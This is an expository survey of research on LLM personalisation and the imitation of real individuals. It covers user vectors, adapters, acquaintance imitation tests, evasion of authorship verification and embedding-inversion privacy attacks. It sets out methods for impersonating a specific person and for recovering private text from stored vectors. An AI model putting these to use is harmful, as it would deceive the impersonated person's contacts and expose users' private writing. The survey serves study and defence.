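Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization*, start from the idea that people are individual in how they differ from others. Their method, DEP, compares a person's past review with other people's reviews of the same book, film or album:

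d = (1/m) × Σⱼ (e − eⱼ)

Here e is the vector of the person's own review and the eⱼ are the vectors of m other reviews. Suppose the person's review is at (0.9, 0.2) and two others are at (0.5, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). The others average (0.6, 0.5), so d is (0.3, −0.3). Since all the reviews are about the same item, subtracting the average should remove much of the shared subject matter, which a single vector normally mixes with style. The difference may still reflect an unusual opinion of the item rather than an unusual way of writing.

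DEP compresses e and d with a sparse autoencoder, a network that encodes its input with only a few nonzero numbers. It then turns each compressed version into a vector for the prompt, which also contains the text of the person's past reviews. Qiu and colleagues scored the generated reviews with METEOR, another word-overlap measure.

| Method (7-billion-parameter model) | Books | Films and TV | Music |
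|---|---|---|---|
| No user information | 0.174 | 0.150 | 0.156 |
| Persona-Plug | 0.223 | 0.172 | 0.171 |
| DEP, vectors only | 0.223 | 0.187 | 0.185 |
| DEP, own vector and review text | 0.311 | 0.233 | 0.227 |
| DEP, both vectors and review text | 0.316 | 0.238 | 0.236 |

Without the review text, DEP did no better than Persona-Plug on books and only slightly better on the other two. With the text, its scores were much higher, and the difference vector added between 0.005 and 0.010. The comparison with other people helps, but by itself it accounts for little of DEP's lead. The task also requires less imitation than it seems to, because even the model without user information received the title and star rating of the review it had to write. These gave it the person's overall opinion, and it had to supply the wording.

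### A memory of the user, and a mixture of types

In Latent Personal Memory, Das and colleagues give each user about 65,000 learned numbers, arranged in slots, instead of a single vector. A network shared by all users compares the question with the slots and turns the matching ones into a soft prefix. To fill the slots, the system reads the user's history in chunks and trains the slots to help predict the next chunk.

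On PersonaMem, this method answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for per-user adapters and 53.3% for the whole history in the prompt. It took 0.9 seconds per answer instead of 3.8. It did well on questions about why a user's preferences had changed (80.8%) and badly on questions about facts the user had mentioned (35.6%, compared with 52.7% for retrieval). On LoCoMo, which tests only recall of a conversation, it scored 33.3%, compared with 71.1% for the full text. Such a compressed memory can hold general tendencies while losing many details. A convincing imitation needs both, since a friend may notice the wrong name for a sister sooner than a slightly wrong tone. Neither benchmark tests whether the model can speak as the user.

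CURP, a method by Wang and colleagues, represents each person using parts that it also uses for other people. It divides the vector of each past item into four pieces and replaces each piece with the nearest of 1,000 prototypes, which it learned from 100,000 items by many users. Each item becomes four code numbers, such as 12, 870, 45 and 303. One part of the system combines the codes into a stable description of the person, and another selects the codes most relevant to the question. Wang and colleagues base the design on a social psychology theory that people see themselves as mixtures of social types, such as teenager or sports fan, and that the mixture depends on context.

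CURP scored 0.543 on tweets, slightly above Persona-Plug's 0.536, and 62.9% on film tags, compared with Persona-Plug's 56.5%. Persona-Plug was better at predicting product ratings. On citations, both did worse than simple retrieval. Replacing each piece with a common prototype removes noise, but it may also remove a phrase that only one person uses, because that phrase probably has no prototype of its own.

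### Per-user adapters

Adapters work inside the model instead of adding something in front of the question. Most use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A Transformer multiplies its word vectors by large matrices of weights. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

W(user) = W + B × A

A 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix W contains a million numbers. If B is 1,000 by 4 and A is 4 by 1,000, the adapter needs only 8,000 numbers to change W. The 4 is called the rank, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes. The adapter changes how the model combines words, as Jaech and Ostendorf's adjustable weights did on a smaller scale in 2017.

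*Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) proposed One PEFT Per User, a method that gives each user their own adapter. It first trains a shared adapter for the task on everyone's data, then trains a personal adapter on each user's history. If the history contains only tweets, without the messages they answered, the personal adapter learns to predict the next word. It therefore doesn't need the autoencoder that Luan and colleagues added in 2017 to learn from such unpaired text.

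Personal adapters have so far done poorly when users have written little. In the comparison by Song and colleagues, they did barely better than no personalisation on product reviews, and Liu and colleagues cite results in which adapters scored 0.449 on tweets, the same as the model without user information. *PLUME* (2026) attributes such results to overfitting, in which an adapter with many parameters memorises a few examples and becomes unreliable on new ones. Lowering the adapter's rank makes it smaller, but this also reduced its performance considerably.

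Instead of training an adapter for each user, a system can generate one with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) turns a written profile of the user and relevant items from their history into a complete adapter in one pass. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) designed a version for phones, where ordinary training needs too much memory. It reads up to eight examples of the user's writing and produces an adapter on the phone.

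They tested it on Amazon reviews by 512 people who were not in the training data, using a one-billion-parameter model and rank-4 adapters. The table shows their prediction scores converted to perplexity.

| Method | ROUGE-1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter for everybody | 33.1 | 17.9 |
| The person's reviews in the prompt | 32.6 | 17.1 |
| Adapter trained on the person's reviews | 33.3 | 17.8 |
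| Generated adapter | 34.1 | 17.9 |
| Adapter generated from another person's reviews | 31.9 | 19.6 |

The generated adapters had the highest ROUGE-1 score and improved it for 77% of users, but the methods they were compared with were fairly weak. The trained adapters received only eight reviews and two training steps, which Augenstein and colleagues justify as typical of a phone, and small models make less use of examples in the prompt than large ones do. The results were also different for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts people's real writing. Putting reviews in the prompt gave the best perplexity, while the generated adapters did no better than the common one. A different training penalty lowered the generated adapters' perplexity to 17.3 with almost the same ROUGE-1, so the difference between the two measures is partly due to how the researchers trained the hypernetwork.

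The score was 2.2 points higher with the right person's reviews than with another person's, but only 1.0 point of that difference is a gain over the common adapter. The other 1.2 points are harm from misleading text, which Romanova and colleagues also found with news articles.

A hypernetwork also builds each user's adapter from shared parts. Each matrix in the adapter is roughly a mixture of 16 learned matrices, in proportions determined by the user's examples. Augenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on users resembling those in the training data, and that an "iconoclastic" user would get a poor result. They expect that only training on that user's own text would help much. People with the most distinctive voices may therefore be the hardest to imitate with methods that skip this training.

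Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, reduce the personal part of an adapter to a short vector. They keep the same A and B for everyone and put the user's vector z between them:

W(user) = W + B × diag(z) × A

Each number in the user's vector z scales one of the directions in which the shared adapter can change the model. With a rank of 4, a vector of (1.5, 0, 0.2, −1) would use the first direction strongly, switch off the second, use a little of the third and reverse the fourth. An encoder estimates z from a few examples of the user's interactions. This method uses both a user vector and an adapter, so the two approaches differ mainly in which numbers are specific to each user rather than shared.

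### What each person costs, and how to remove them

The storage figures below assume four bytes per number.

| Method | What the system stores for one person | Size | What adding a person requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | Their writing or a summary | Depends on the history | Nothing, but every question takes longer |
| Personality Latents | 128 numbers | 0.5 kilobytes | One pass, and optionally 30 seconds of refinement |
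| Persona-Plug | A vector for each past item | Grows with the history | One encoder pass per item |
| Latent Personal Memory | About 65,000 numbers | 260 kilobytes | Training on their history |
| Adapter, one-billion-parameter model, rank 4 | 630,272 numbers | 2.5 megabytes | Training, or one pass of a hypernetwork |
| The same, rank 32 | 5 million numbers | 20 megabytes | Training, or one pass of a hypernetwork |

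For the 74,003 users of the 2016 model, latents would take up about 38 megabytes and rank-4 adapters about 187 gigabytes. Larger models need larger adapters. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that separate adapters for all the users in LaMP would take 10,000 hours to train on a high-end graphics processor and 18 terabytes to store. Persona-Plug needed about 100 hours and 150 gigabytes.

Removing someone from any of these systems looks easy, because the operator can delete their text, vector or adapter, and the model then receives no information about them. People can delete a generated adapter on their phone, or a personal adapter they keep themselves, without the operator. Liu and colleagues suggest that users compute their own Persona-Plug vectors and upload only those, so their text stays on their device, although others can sometimes recover text from a vector.

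Deleting a person's latent or adapter doesn't remove all of their influence if their writing helped train the shared components. The projector in Personality Latents, the prototypes in CURP and the hypernetworks all retain some influence from their training users. Augenstein and colleagues propose differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that the trained network depends very little on any one participant, but they have not yet tested how much this would reduce quality.

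Methods that represent one user partly with other users' writing spread each person's data further. A review may contribute to the DEP vectors of anyone else who reviewed the same book. *CoPersona* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fills gaps in one user's history with summaries of similar users, which can briefly quote their posts. To remove someone from such a system, the operator also has to find and rebuild any other users' profiles that draw on that person's writing.

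A copied latent can also remain useful after the original system is gone. Cho and Cheong kept the latents they had trained with Qwen and trained only a new projector for Llama, a model from a different company. For people absent from training, Llama's MBTI score was 0.592 with the right person's latent and 0.492 with someone else's, a much weaker effect than with Qwen. Someone who has kept a person's 512-byte latent may therefore be able to use it with a later model, even if the person's posts are no longer available.

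## How closely present models imitate a real individual

Since 2025, three research groups have tested whether people can tell a large language model's imitation from someone they know, and others have used authorship software to assess the imitations. Friends still pick out the real person more often than not, although in the best result so far they accepted a model as genuine in 44% of chats.

### Chats with people who know the person

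Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*, built imitations of 12 people and recruited 114 of their acquaintances as judges. Each judge chatted by text for three minutes, sometimes with the real person and sometimes with a model, and then rated the partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human). Some set topics needed little personal knowledge, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, while others needed a lot, such as a favourite holiday. The system sent the model's replies at the real person's typing speed.

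Three of the models (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1) worked from a prompt that included a sample chat of 15 to 38 messages. The researchers fine-tuned the fourth, Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, by training it further on the person's own messages with LoRA adapters. All the prompted models and most of the fine-tuned versions also had a memory of the person's life. To build it, a language model summarised old conversations as separate memories, combined related ones, and grouped these under general themes, such as two years of quiz competitions. During a chat, the system chose a relevant theme and looked up the details under it.

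| Who was chatting | Passed as the person | Rating, general topics | Rating, personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5.4% | 2.33 | 1.82 |
| o1, prompted | 12.5% | 1.77 | 2.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25.0% | 2.79 | 3.06 |
| Llama, 500 training examples | 25.4% | 3.08 | 2.53 |
| Llama, 4,000 examples | 35.1% | 2.81 | 4.11 |
| Llama, largest training set, no memory | 42.1% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
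| Llama, largest training set, with memory | 44.4% | 3.19 | 4.17 |
| The real person | 70.5% | 4.39 | 5.05 |

The real people failed to convince their own acquaintances in 29.5% of chats, so a perfect imitation would score about 70%. The best model was 26 percentage points below that, a gap nearly five times its standard error. Llama, fine-tuned on 500 examples, matched Claude, the best prompted model. That is a small amount of text for anyone who messages regularly, but much more than the single sample chat in Claude's prompt. The comparison therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning would work better if both methods had the same evidence of the person's style.

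Memory added only 2.3 points to the pass rate, well within the margin of error. It seemed to help on personal topics and slightly hurt on general ones. Shi and colleagues noticed that models sometimes inserted a remembered detail into a conversation where it didn't belong.

In the Personal Imitation Game, a judge talks to a real person and an impersonator in the same chat and must decide which is real. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) first ran the game with people only. In each of 30 rounds, one friend imitated another for up to ten minutes while a third tried to pick the real one. The judges were right in 17 rounds (57%), hardly better than guessing. The set topics, such as how to stop a runaway train, were meant to keep players from asking personal questions that would reveal the answer.

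The researchers then had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro imitate the paper's lead author, without any fine-tuning. For each reply, the system retrieved 50 passages from an archive of 434,085 messages that he and 2,949 other people had exchanged between 2013 and 2024. The prompt also contained his personality test scores, a description of his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography. The 20 participants were friends who had known him for 2 to 13 years, and nobody told them that an AI was involved. The judges chose the model over a friend imitating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and over the author himself in 7 of 20. At the end, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected one of the players might be an AI.

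The rate of 7 in 20, or 35%, is not directly comparable with the 44.4% in the earlier test, because judges in that test could call both the model and the real person human, whereas judges in the game had to reject one of them. Suppose a judge has one chat with each, picks whichever seemed human, and tosses a coin if both did or neither did. At the pass rates Shi and colleagues report, the judge would choose the fine-tuned model with a probability of 0.5 − (0.705 − 0.444)/2 = 0.37. This is close to the game's 35%, even though the two tests used different models and methods.

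### What 7 wins in 20 rounds can show

If the friends could not tell the model from the author, they would choose the model in about 10 of the 20 rounds. They chose it in 7. If they were only guessing, the chance of their choosing it 7 times or fewer would be 13%. Adding the chance of an equally lopsided result in the other direction, 13 times or more, gives the p-value of 0.26 that Wellyanto and colleagues report. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference real, so the result is "not distinguishable from chance".

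Twenty rounds are too few to conclude that friends can't distinguish the model from the man. With 20 rounds, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if friends choose the model in 5 rounds or fewer, or in 15 or more. If friends really choose the model 35% of the time, the chance that they choose it in 5 rounds or fewer is about 25%. About three out of four studies of this size would therefore miss the difference, even though it is large. If friends chose the model at the same rate over 60 rounds, or 21 times, the p-value would be about 0.03.

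The 95% confidence interval is more informative than the p-value. For 7 wins in 20, it runs from 18% to 57%, so the data are compatible with friends choosing the model half the time or less than a fifth of the time.

To show that two things are indistinguishable, researchers first have to define the largest difference they will ignore. They might decide, for example, that a true rate between 40% and 60% is close enough. They then need enough rounds to rule out rates outside that range. Even if the judges split exactly evenly, this would take about 100 rounds. Since luck usually moves the result away from an even split, a study would need well over 200 to have a good chance of succeeding.

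The 7 wins in 10 against a human impersonator are just as uncertain, with an interval from 40% to 89%. Beating a friend's imitation is also a weaker achievement than being indistinguishable from the author, because the friend may be bad at imitating him. Wellyanto and colleagues treat both rates as suggestive. They also point out that the author had to answer two chats at once while a separate copy of the model handled each, and that the friends had already read the model's messages in an earlier round. Handling two chats may have made the author less convincing, and the earlier round may have made the model easier to recognise.

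### How friends recognised the model

In the game, friends could often identify the model because it exaggerated the author's habits. They noticed too many emojis and the same greeting used three times. One friend knew that the author tends to save "let's gooooo" for the end of a conversation, but the model used it much too early. Retrieved messages show a model which expressions a person uses, but may be a poor guide to how often or when the person uses them.

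The model also disagreed too little. One friend called the other player incompetent and got no response, which seemed suspicious because the real author would have pushed back. Others found that the model summarised what everyone had said or avoided direct questions. It seldom invented facts but made little use of the ones it had. When the author mentioned New Orleans, one friend recognised a trip they had taken together. The model had seen the same exchange but didn't follow up on it. Some of this may be due to the prompt, which told the model to stay on topic. The prompt also forbade repeated messages, but friends still complained about repetition.

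The prompted models in the earlier acquaintance test were too polished and too enthusiastic, even when they used the person's abbreviations and emojis. The fine-tuned models suddenly changed the subject or their opinion. Shi and colleagues suggest that these shifts come from the training messages, in which people often react to events outside the conversation that the model has no information about. Questions about current events also revealed both kinds as models.

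Politeness and polish probably come from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) tested this with 998 real conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers hid the user's last message in each conversation and had GPT-5 predict it. A second model scored how much each message resembled the way users write, from 1 to 5. The real messages averaged 4.07 and GPT-5's averaged 2.94. GPT-5 was trying to sound like a user in general, so a prompted model may miss the tone of ordinary people even when it isn't imitating a particular person.

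In the test by Shi and colleagues, texting the person often and having experience with AI both predicted whether a judge would detect the model, but closeness to the person was not a significant predictor. Even friends and siblings struggled if they rarely exchanged messages with the person, presumably because they knew the person's voice and opinions but not how they punctuated their texts.

People also write differently to different acquaintances, a problem the 2016 Speaker-Addressee Model was designed to address. An early version of the system in the Personal Imitation Game used only the author's WhatsApp messages, which were mostly to family, and its replies were polite and reserved. Another version used only his messages from the dating app Tinder, and its replies were aggressively flirtatious. The final version searched his messages from all six platforms together, without distinguishing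 between types of relationship.

### Style, opinions and judgement

Strangers are much easier to fool than friends. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Individual Turing Test*, using ten years of one volunteer's private messages. They built five imitations with Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. One was fine-tuned, one used retrieval, one used the A-Mem memory system, and two combined fine-tuning with either retrieval or memory. Each judge saw the volunteer's real answer mixed in with the five generated ones and ranked all six by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. There were 60 questions, half everyday chat and half about opinions. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and the other five were strangers who had read a short profile.

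The strangers ranked the answers from the memory system without fine-tuning significantly above the volunteer's own answers. The friends put the real answers first most often, ranked them significantly above those of the best imitation, and placed the strangers' favourite method among the worst. A stranger can only check an answer against the profile and a general idea of how such a person talks, and a fluent, sensible answer easily meets that standard. Success in an ordinary Turing test, where the model only has to seem human, is therefore little evidence that it can imitate an individual. The reversal between friends and strangers is striking, although the study's exact p-values are probably too small, because the statistical test treats every ranking as independent when only 12 people made them.

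According to Guo and colleagues, fine-tuning mainly helped with everyday chat, where brevity and tone matter most, while retrieval and memory helped with opinions. Their friends preferred fine-tuning with retrieval to retrieval alone in 69% of comparisons and to fine-tuning alone in 61%. Asked about favourite films, the fine-tuned model gave a short, casual answer about mysteries and science fiction. The retrieval model named *The Lord of the Rings* but was wordier and less personal. The combined model was brief and specific, with *Interstellar* as its example. However, these answers don't quite agree about the volunteer's taste, so a specific answer may still be wrong.

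Scores such as BLEU improved as the researchers extended the archive from the most recent year to about the last eight years, then levelled off or fell slightly as they went back further. Older messages may contain slang and opinions that the person has since dropped.

A model can reproduce a person's style and stated opinions without making the same judgements. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* tested this with 1,656 video calls between strangers, who then rated how much they liked each other. The researchers built a "twin" of each person from that person's other calls, let the two twins talk, and compared the twins' liking for each other with the real ratings. Fine-tuning a twin on the person's speech did not improve its predictions of whom that person would like, and in a second, exploratory round it made them worse.

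Questionnaires have a similar problem, because a model can score well by describing an average person. If most people's answers lie between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, a model that answers 3.5 for everyone is rarely wrong by more than half a point. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models predicting people's personality scores from their writing often stayed close to such averages. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though a limited one. Wellyanto and colleagues cite work by Peng and colleagues in which the answers of digital twins built from more than 500 of a person's survey answers correlated only 0.20 with that person's other responses.

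### Software as the judge

Authorship verification software can judge thousands of imitations, far more than a group of friends could read. Many of these systems use a neural network that turns each text into a vector. Training moves the vectors of two texts closer together if the same person wrote them and further apart if different people did. The software then attributes two texts to the same person if the distance between their vectors is below a threshold the user sets. If the vectors also represent topic, an imitation can pass just by being about the same subject as the person's own texts.

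*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) imitate 400 ordinary writers. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, then wrote a full text from the summary. Verification software compared the result with the original. As a control, four of the models also wrote from the summary alone.

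| Kind of writing | Accepted as the same author, five samples | Accepted, summary alone |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Reddit posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

When a model was given only the summary and no samples of the person's writing, the software still accepted over 90% of the news articles. Most of that success must come from the content, since the generated text covered the same points as the original. Adding samples raised the acceptance rate by only a few points for news and about eleven for emails (the difference between the two columns). Wang and colleagues also found that increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the person harder to recognise, perhaps because a narrow selection shows less of how they write.

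The 96% score for emails seems to contradict *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026). Zeng and Nini also used GPT-4o and emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, but their software rejected most of the imitations. One important difference is that they had GPT-4o rewrite a single text by an unrelated person in each target's style, so the subject matter no longer helped the imitations pass. They also used six established verification methods instead of training their own, and for three of these they replaced most topic words with grammatical labels.

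Zeng and Nini expressed the results as likelihood ratios, which courts can use to weigh forensic evidence. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the target wrote the text, divided by its probability if someone else did. A ratio of 10 favours the target as strongly as a ratio of 0.1 favours someone else. For most combinations of method and prompt, the average ratio was below 1. The test included tweets, text messages and emails, and the evidence against the imitations was strongest for tweets and weakest for emails. Detailed prompts that had the model plan, draft and vote on several versions worked no better than a one-sentence instruction.

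Two of the methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected real texts by other people. Zeng and Nini found a likely reason, which is that GPT-4o's texts had a more varied vocabulary than the target's own writing. People constantly reuse the same ordinary words and constructions. The friends in the Personal Imitation Game complained of too much repetition, but the two findings may both be true, because a model can repeat a few conspicuous catchphrases and still lack the many small repetitions that nobody notices. If so, the software may be rejecting some imitations because they look machine-written rather than because they miss the target's style.

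*PersonalBench* (2026) partly separates a model's ability to give each author a distinct voice from its ability to reproduce the author's own. Models wrote 1,000 texts in the styles of 50 authors. The software was good at recognising when two generated texts imitated the same author, with an AUC of 0.918 (0.5 would be guessing), but its AUC was only 0.632 when it had to match a generated text to the author's real writing. The models therefore gave each author a distinct voice, but it was not very close to the author's own. The 2018 test of personality in television characters could not have detected this failure.

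Software judges are also more reliable on some kinds of text than on others. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) compared two judges, vectors designed to represent style and GPT-4o, on pairs of texts, one by a person and the other GPT-4o's attempt to continue that person's writing. The vectors identified the human text in 82% of pairs and GPT-4o in 68%. For podcast transcripts, the vectors were right every time and GPT-4o only 33% of the time, which is worse than guessing. For fiction, however, GPT-4o was right 96% of the time and the vectors 70%. A judge that works well on stories or essays may therefore fail on chat.

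### Copying and imitation

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six more recent models between December 2025 and January 2026. They chose the 100 Amazon reviewers whose reviews were most consistent in style. Each model read three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in total, and wrote a new one about a different kind of product. The researchers measured style with LUAR, a widely used authorship network. Two reviews by the same person were on average 0.197 apart, and two by different people 0.371. A threshold of 0.265 best separated the two groups.

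Half of the prompts contained only a request for a review in the person's style. The other half included more guidance and a ban on copying sentences or phrases. The last two columns show how many generated sentences exactly matched a sentence in the person's own reviews.

| Model | Met the same-author threshold | Copied sentences, simple prompt | Copied sentences, copying forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
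| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 38 | 2 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34 | 47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 13 | 1 |

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. It wrote 200 reviews with each type of prompt and reused between three and four whole sentences per review, even when the prompt forbade this. In other places it changed only the product. For example, one reviewer wondered why they hadn't thought of a certain brand before buying a Proctor-Silex, and Gemini repeated the sentence almost word for word with a different ending.

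People naturally repeat some of their own sentences. When Gupta and Ishihara compared three reviews by each person with that person's other three, they found 58 identical sentences. That comparison covered more text than the one for the models, so Gemini's excess is larger than the difference in raw counts. Most of the other models repeated the person's sentences less often than the person did, which fits the finding that GPT-4o's vocabulary was too varied. A good imitation should reuse about as many phrases as the real writer does.

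Copying can be useful to an impersonator because the sentences are the victim's own and may get past verification software, though anyone who has the original messages can find the source. But it is poor evidence that a model has learned how someone writes, because it can't show how the person would phrase something they have never said. Gupta and Ishihara therefore recommend checking for copied text whenever software rates an imitation highly. They consider Claude's results more consistent with real imitation than Gemini's, though very few of Claude's texts met the threshold.

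People who wrote consistently were easier to imitate. Among the reviewers, the rank correlation between the variation in a person's style and the imitation's distance from that style was 0.66 for Gemini and 0.51 for Claude. How unusual a person's style was had no reliable effect. Augenstein and colleagues expected unusual writers to be imitated poorly, and this result is some evidence against that, although they had generated adapters in mind rather than prompts. All 100 reviewers were exceptionally consistent, so the models would probably do worse on ordinary writers.

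Differences between the tests may explain why most models scored near zero here, compared with a pass rate of 44.4% among acquaintances. The most successful model in the acquaintance test had trained on a large part of someone's message history, whereas these models saw three reviews. The acquaintances also read a few short messages in three minutes, while the software had about 700 words of continuous prose and measured small regularities that people rarely notice. But software that compares finished texts can't detect that someone failed to push back or forgot a shared trip. As Gupta and Ishihara point out, a text that fails verification may still fool the person who receives it. They also cite Alperin and colleagues (2025), whose more strategic attacks with open models got past software in up to 78% of impersonation attempts.

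### Whether newer models would do better

All three acquaintance tests, including the Personal Imitation Game, which appeared in November 2026, used models released in 2024. Newer models have superseded those models and the ones that Wang, Gupta and their colleagues tested. No acquaintance test appears to have covered a model released since mid-2026.

More capable models haven't reliably been better at imitating a person from a few samples. In an earlier test on 50 Amazon reviewers, Thompson and Ishihara found that ChatGPT kept using its own characteristic words, and that version 4 was only modestly better than version 3.5. GPT-5.2 was much more capable than either, but none of its reviews met the same-author threshold in the later test.

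Fine-tuning, though, is probably a better guide than prompting to what current models can do. It produced the best imitations in both acquaintance tests that included it, but the fine-tuned models had only seven or eight billion parameters. A much larger recent model, fine-tuned in the same way on a person's full message archive, could plausibly pass as that person more than 44.4% of the time.

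## What a user vector and its source archive reveal

To imitate someone, a system turns an archive of their messages into a user vector, a search index or an adapter, and then produces replies. Different people have access at each stage. Whoever collects the archive can read all of it, including what other people wrote. A thief or a curious employee may get only the vectors, and a stranger who chats with the imitation sees only its replies.

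### Traits nobody entered

Speaker embeddings work because people who write alike get similar vectors, so training groups users by country or age without labels. Anyone who holds the vectors can use this grouping to guess traits that a person never mentioned. Suppose an attacker copies the table of vectors for 74,003 Twitter users and learns from public profiles where 500 of them live. If nine of the ten people in that group with the closest vectors to another user's live in Britain, the attacker can guess that this user does too.

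A single vector is harder to interpret, because its numbers have no fixed meaning. The attacker also needs either vectors from the same system for people with known traits, or the decoder that goes with the vector. With the decoder, the attacker can ask "Where do you live?" and read the answer.

These guesses are often wrong. The classifiers that Cho and Cheong trained to predict personality from such vectors beat chance but made many mistakes. Such a guess is weak evidence about one person, but it could help someone choose targets from thousands of people. A wrong guess can also do harm, since the person doesn't know about it and can't correct it.

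### The persona inference attack

In *You Don't Know My Favorite Color*, Li, Song and Fan (2022) measured how much an attacker can learn from a chatbot's internal vectors. They trained a version of the language model GPT-2 on the invented characters' conversations in Persona-Chat. The model's last layer produces a vector for each message. The attacker can't see the model's weights, but can send it messages from writers with known traits and collect the vectors. The attacker then trains a small two-layer network to predict a persona sentence, such as "I am a vegan", from a vector.

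The network chose the right sentence from 4,332 possibilities 37.59% of the time. Always choosing the most common sentence would have been right 0.72% of the time.

Many of the correct predictions repeat what the message said. One speaker wrote that they were vegan, and the network predicted "I am a vegan". The attack therefore mostly recovers message content from vectors that an operator might have considered unreadable. The result is less direct evidence about user vectors, because each vector in the experiment represented one message by an invented character. A vector built from a real person's whole history may reveal more about lasting traits, but the experiment didn't test this.

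As a defence, the researchers retrained the chatbot alongside a stand-in attacker of their own, with two extra penalties:

L = L(words) + 10 × L(flat) + L(adversarial)

L(words) is the usual penalty for failing to predict the next word. L(flat) pushes the chatbot towards vectors from which the stand-in attacker assigns equal probability to every persona sentence. L(adversarial) trains the stand-in attacker to improve its guesses while training the chatbot to change its vectors so that those guesses fail. The researchers then froze the chatbot and trained a new attacker on its vectors.

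| Extra penalties | Attacker's accuracy | Share of the attacker's most frequent answer | Chatbot's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.59% | 1.34% | 14.8 |
| Flat only | 14.43% | 10.60% | 28.9 |
| Adversarial only | 0.53% | 99.84% | 18.7 |
| Both | 0.53% | 81.87% | 19.7 |

With both penalties, the attacker did worse than it would have by always choosing the most common sentence. Most of its predictions were the same answer, "My favorite color is blue". Li, Song and Fan warn that such a fixed answer can leak information, because an attacker who recognises it can rule it out. This matters most when there are few possible answers.

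They also write that the defence has almost no negative influence on the chatbot's usefulness, but it raised perplexity by a third, which is clearly not negligible. The chatbot's replies overlapped with the real ones about as much as before (single-word BLEU fell from 0.121 to 0.119). For comparison, adding speaker vectors in 2016 lowered perplexity by only about a tenth, although with different models and data.

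The defence was weaker when the attacker only had to guess the general topic of a persona sentence. The researchers sorted the sentences into eight groups, such as food, jobs and pets, and gave the defender examples from only five of them. The attacker named the right group 72.37% of the time without the defence and 30.26% with it. Always choosing the most common group would have been right 22.67% of the time. Country and age are also broad categories, so they too may be harder to hide than a single fact.

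A user vector is meant to give the decoder information about who wrote a message, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't need. If this kind of training removed all of a person's traits from the vector, the imitation would be no better than the non-personalised baseline.

### Recovering the text itself

More recent attacks reconstruct the original text instead of choosing from a list. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, attacked three embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector for search and retrieval. They used vec2text, a method that Morris and colleagues introduced in 2023. One network generates a first guess at the text from the stolen vector. The attacker puts this guess through the same embedding model to get a second vector. Another network uses the difference between the two vectors to revise the guess, and the process repeats up to five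 times.

The attacker needs access to the embedding model, which any customer of a commercial model has, and a large collection of texts paired with their vectors for training. For OpenAI's model, training took about 60 hours on five graphics processors. The table shows how often the attack recovered the exact text, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces, for 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long.

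| Kind of text | GTR-base (open) | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General prompts | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Paraphrases of the general prompts | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia sentences | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Computer code | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

The health-related texts were instructions to a chatbot that contained words like "symptom" or "vaccine", not medical records. Many had predictable openings such as "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack with a random vector or with none, so it is unknown how much predictable phrasing helped. It can't explain all the exact recoveries, since nobody could guess half of these sentences exactly from their usual openings. Inexact recoveries can also be harmful if they include the name of the illness, but the researchers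 didn't measure how often this happened.

Many text messages are as short as these prompts, so a system that stores a vector for each message is vulnerable to this attack. Persona-Plug, for example, stores one for each past item. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results of the original method and found that recovery gets worse as texts get longer, although the method did recover some password-like strings.

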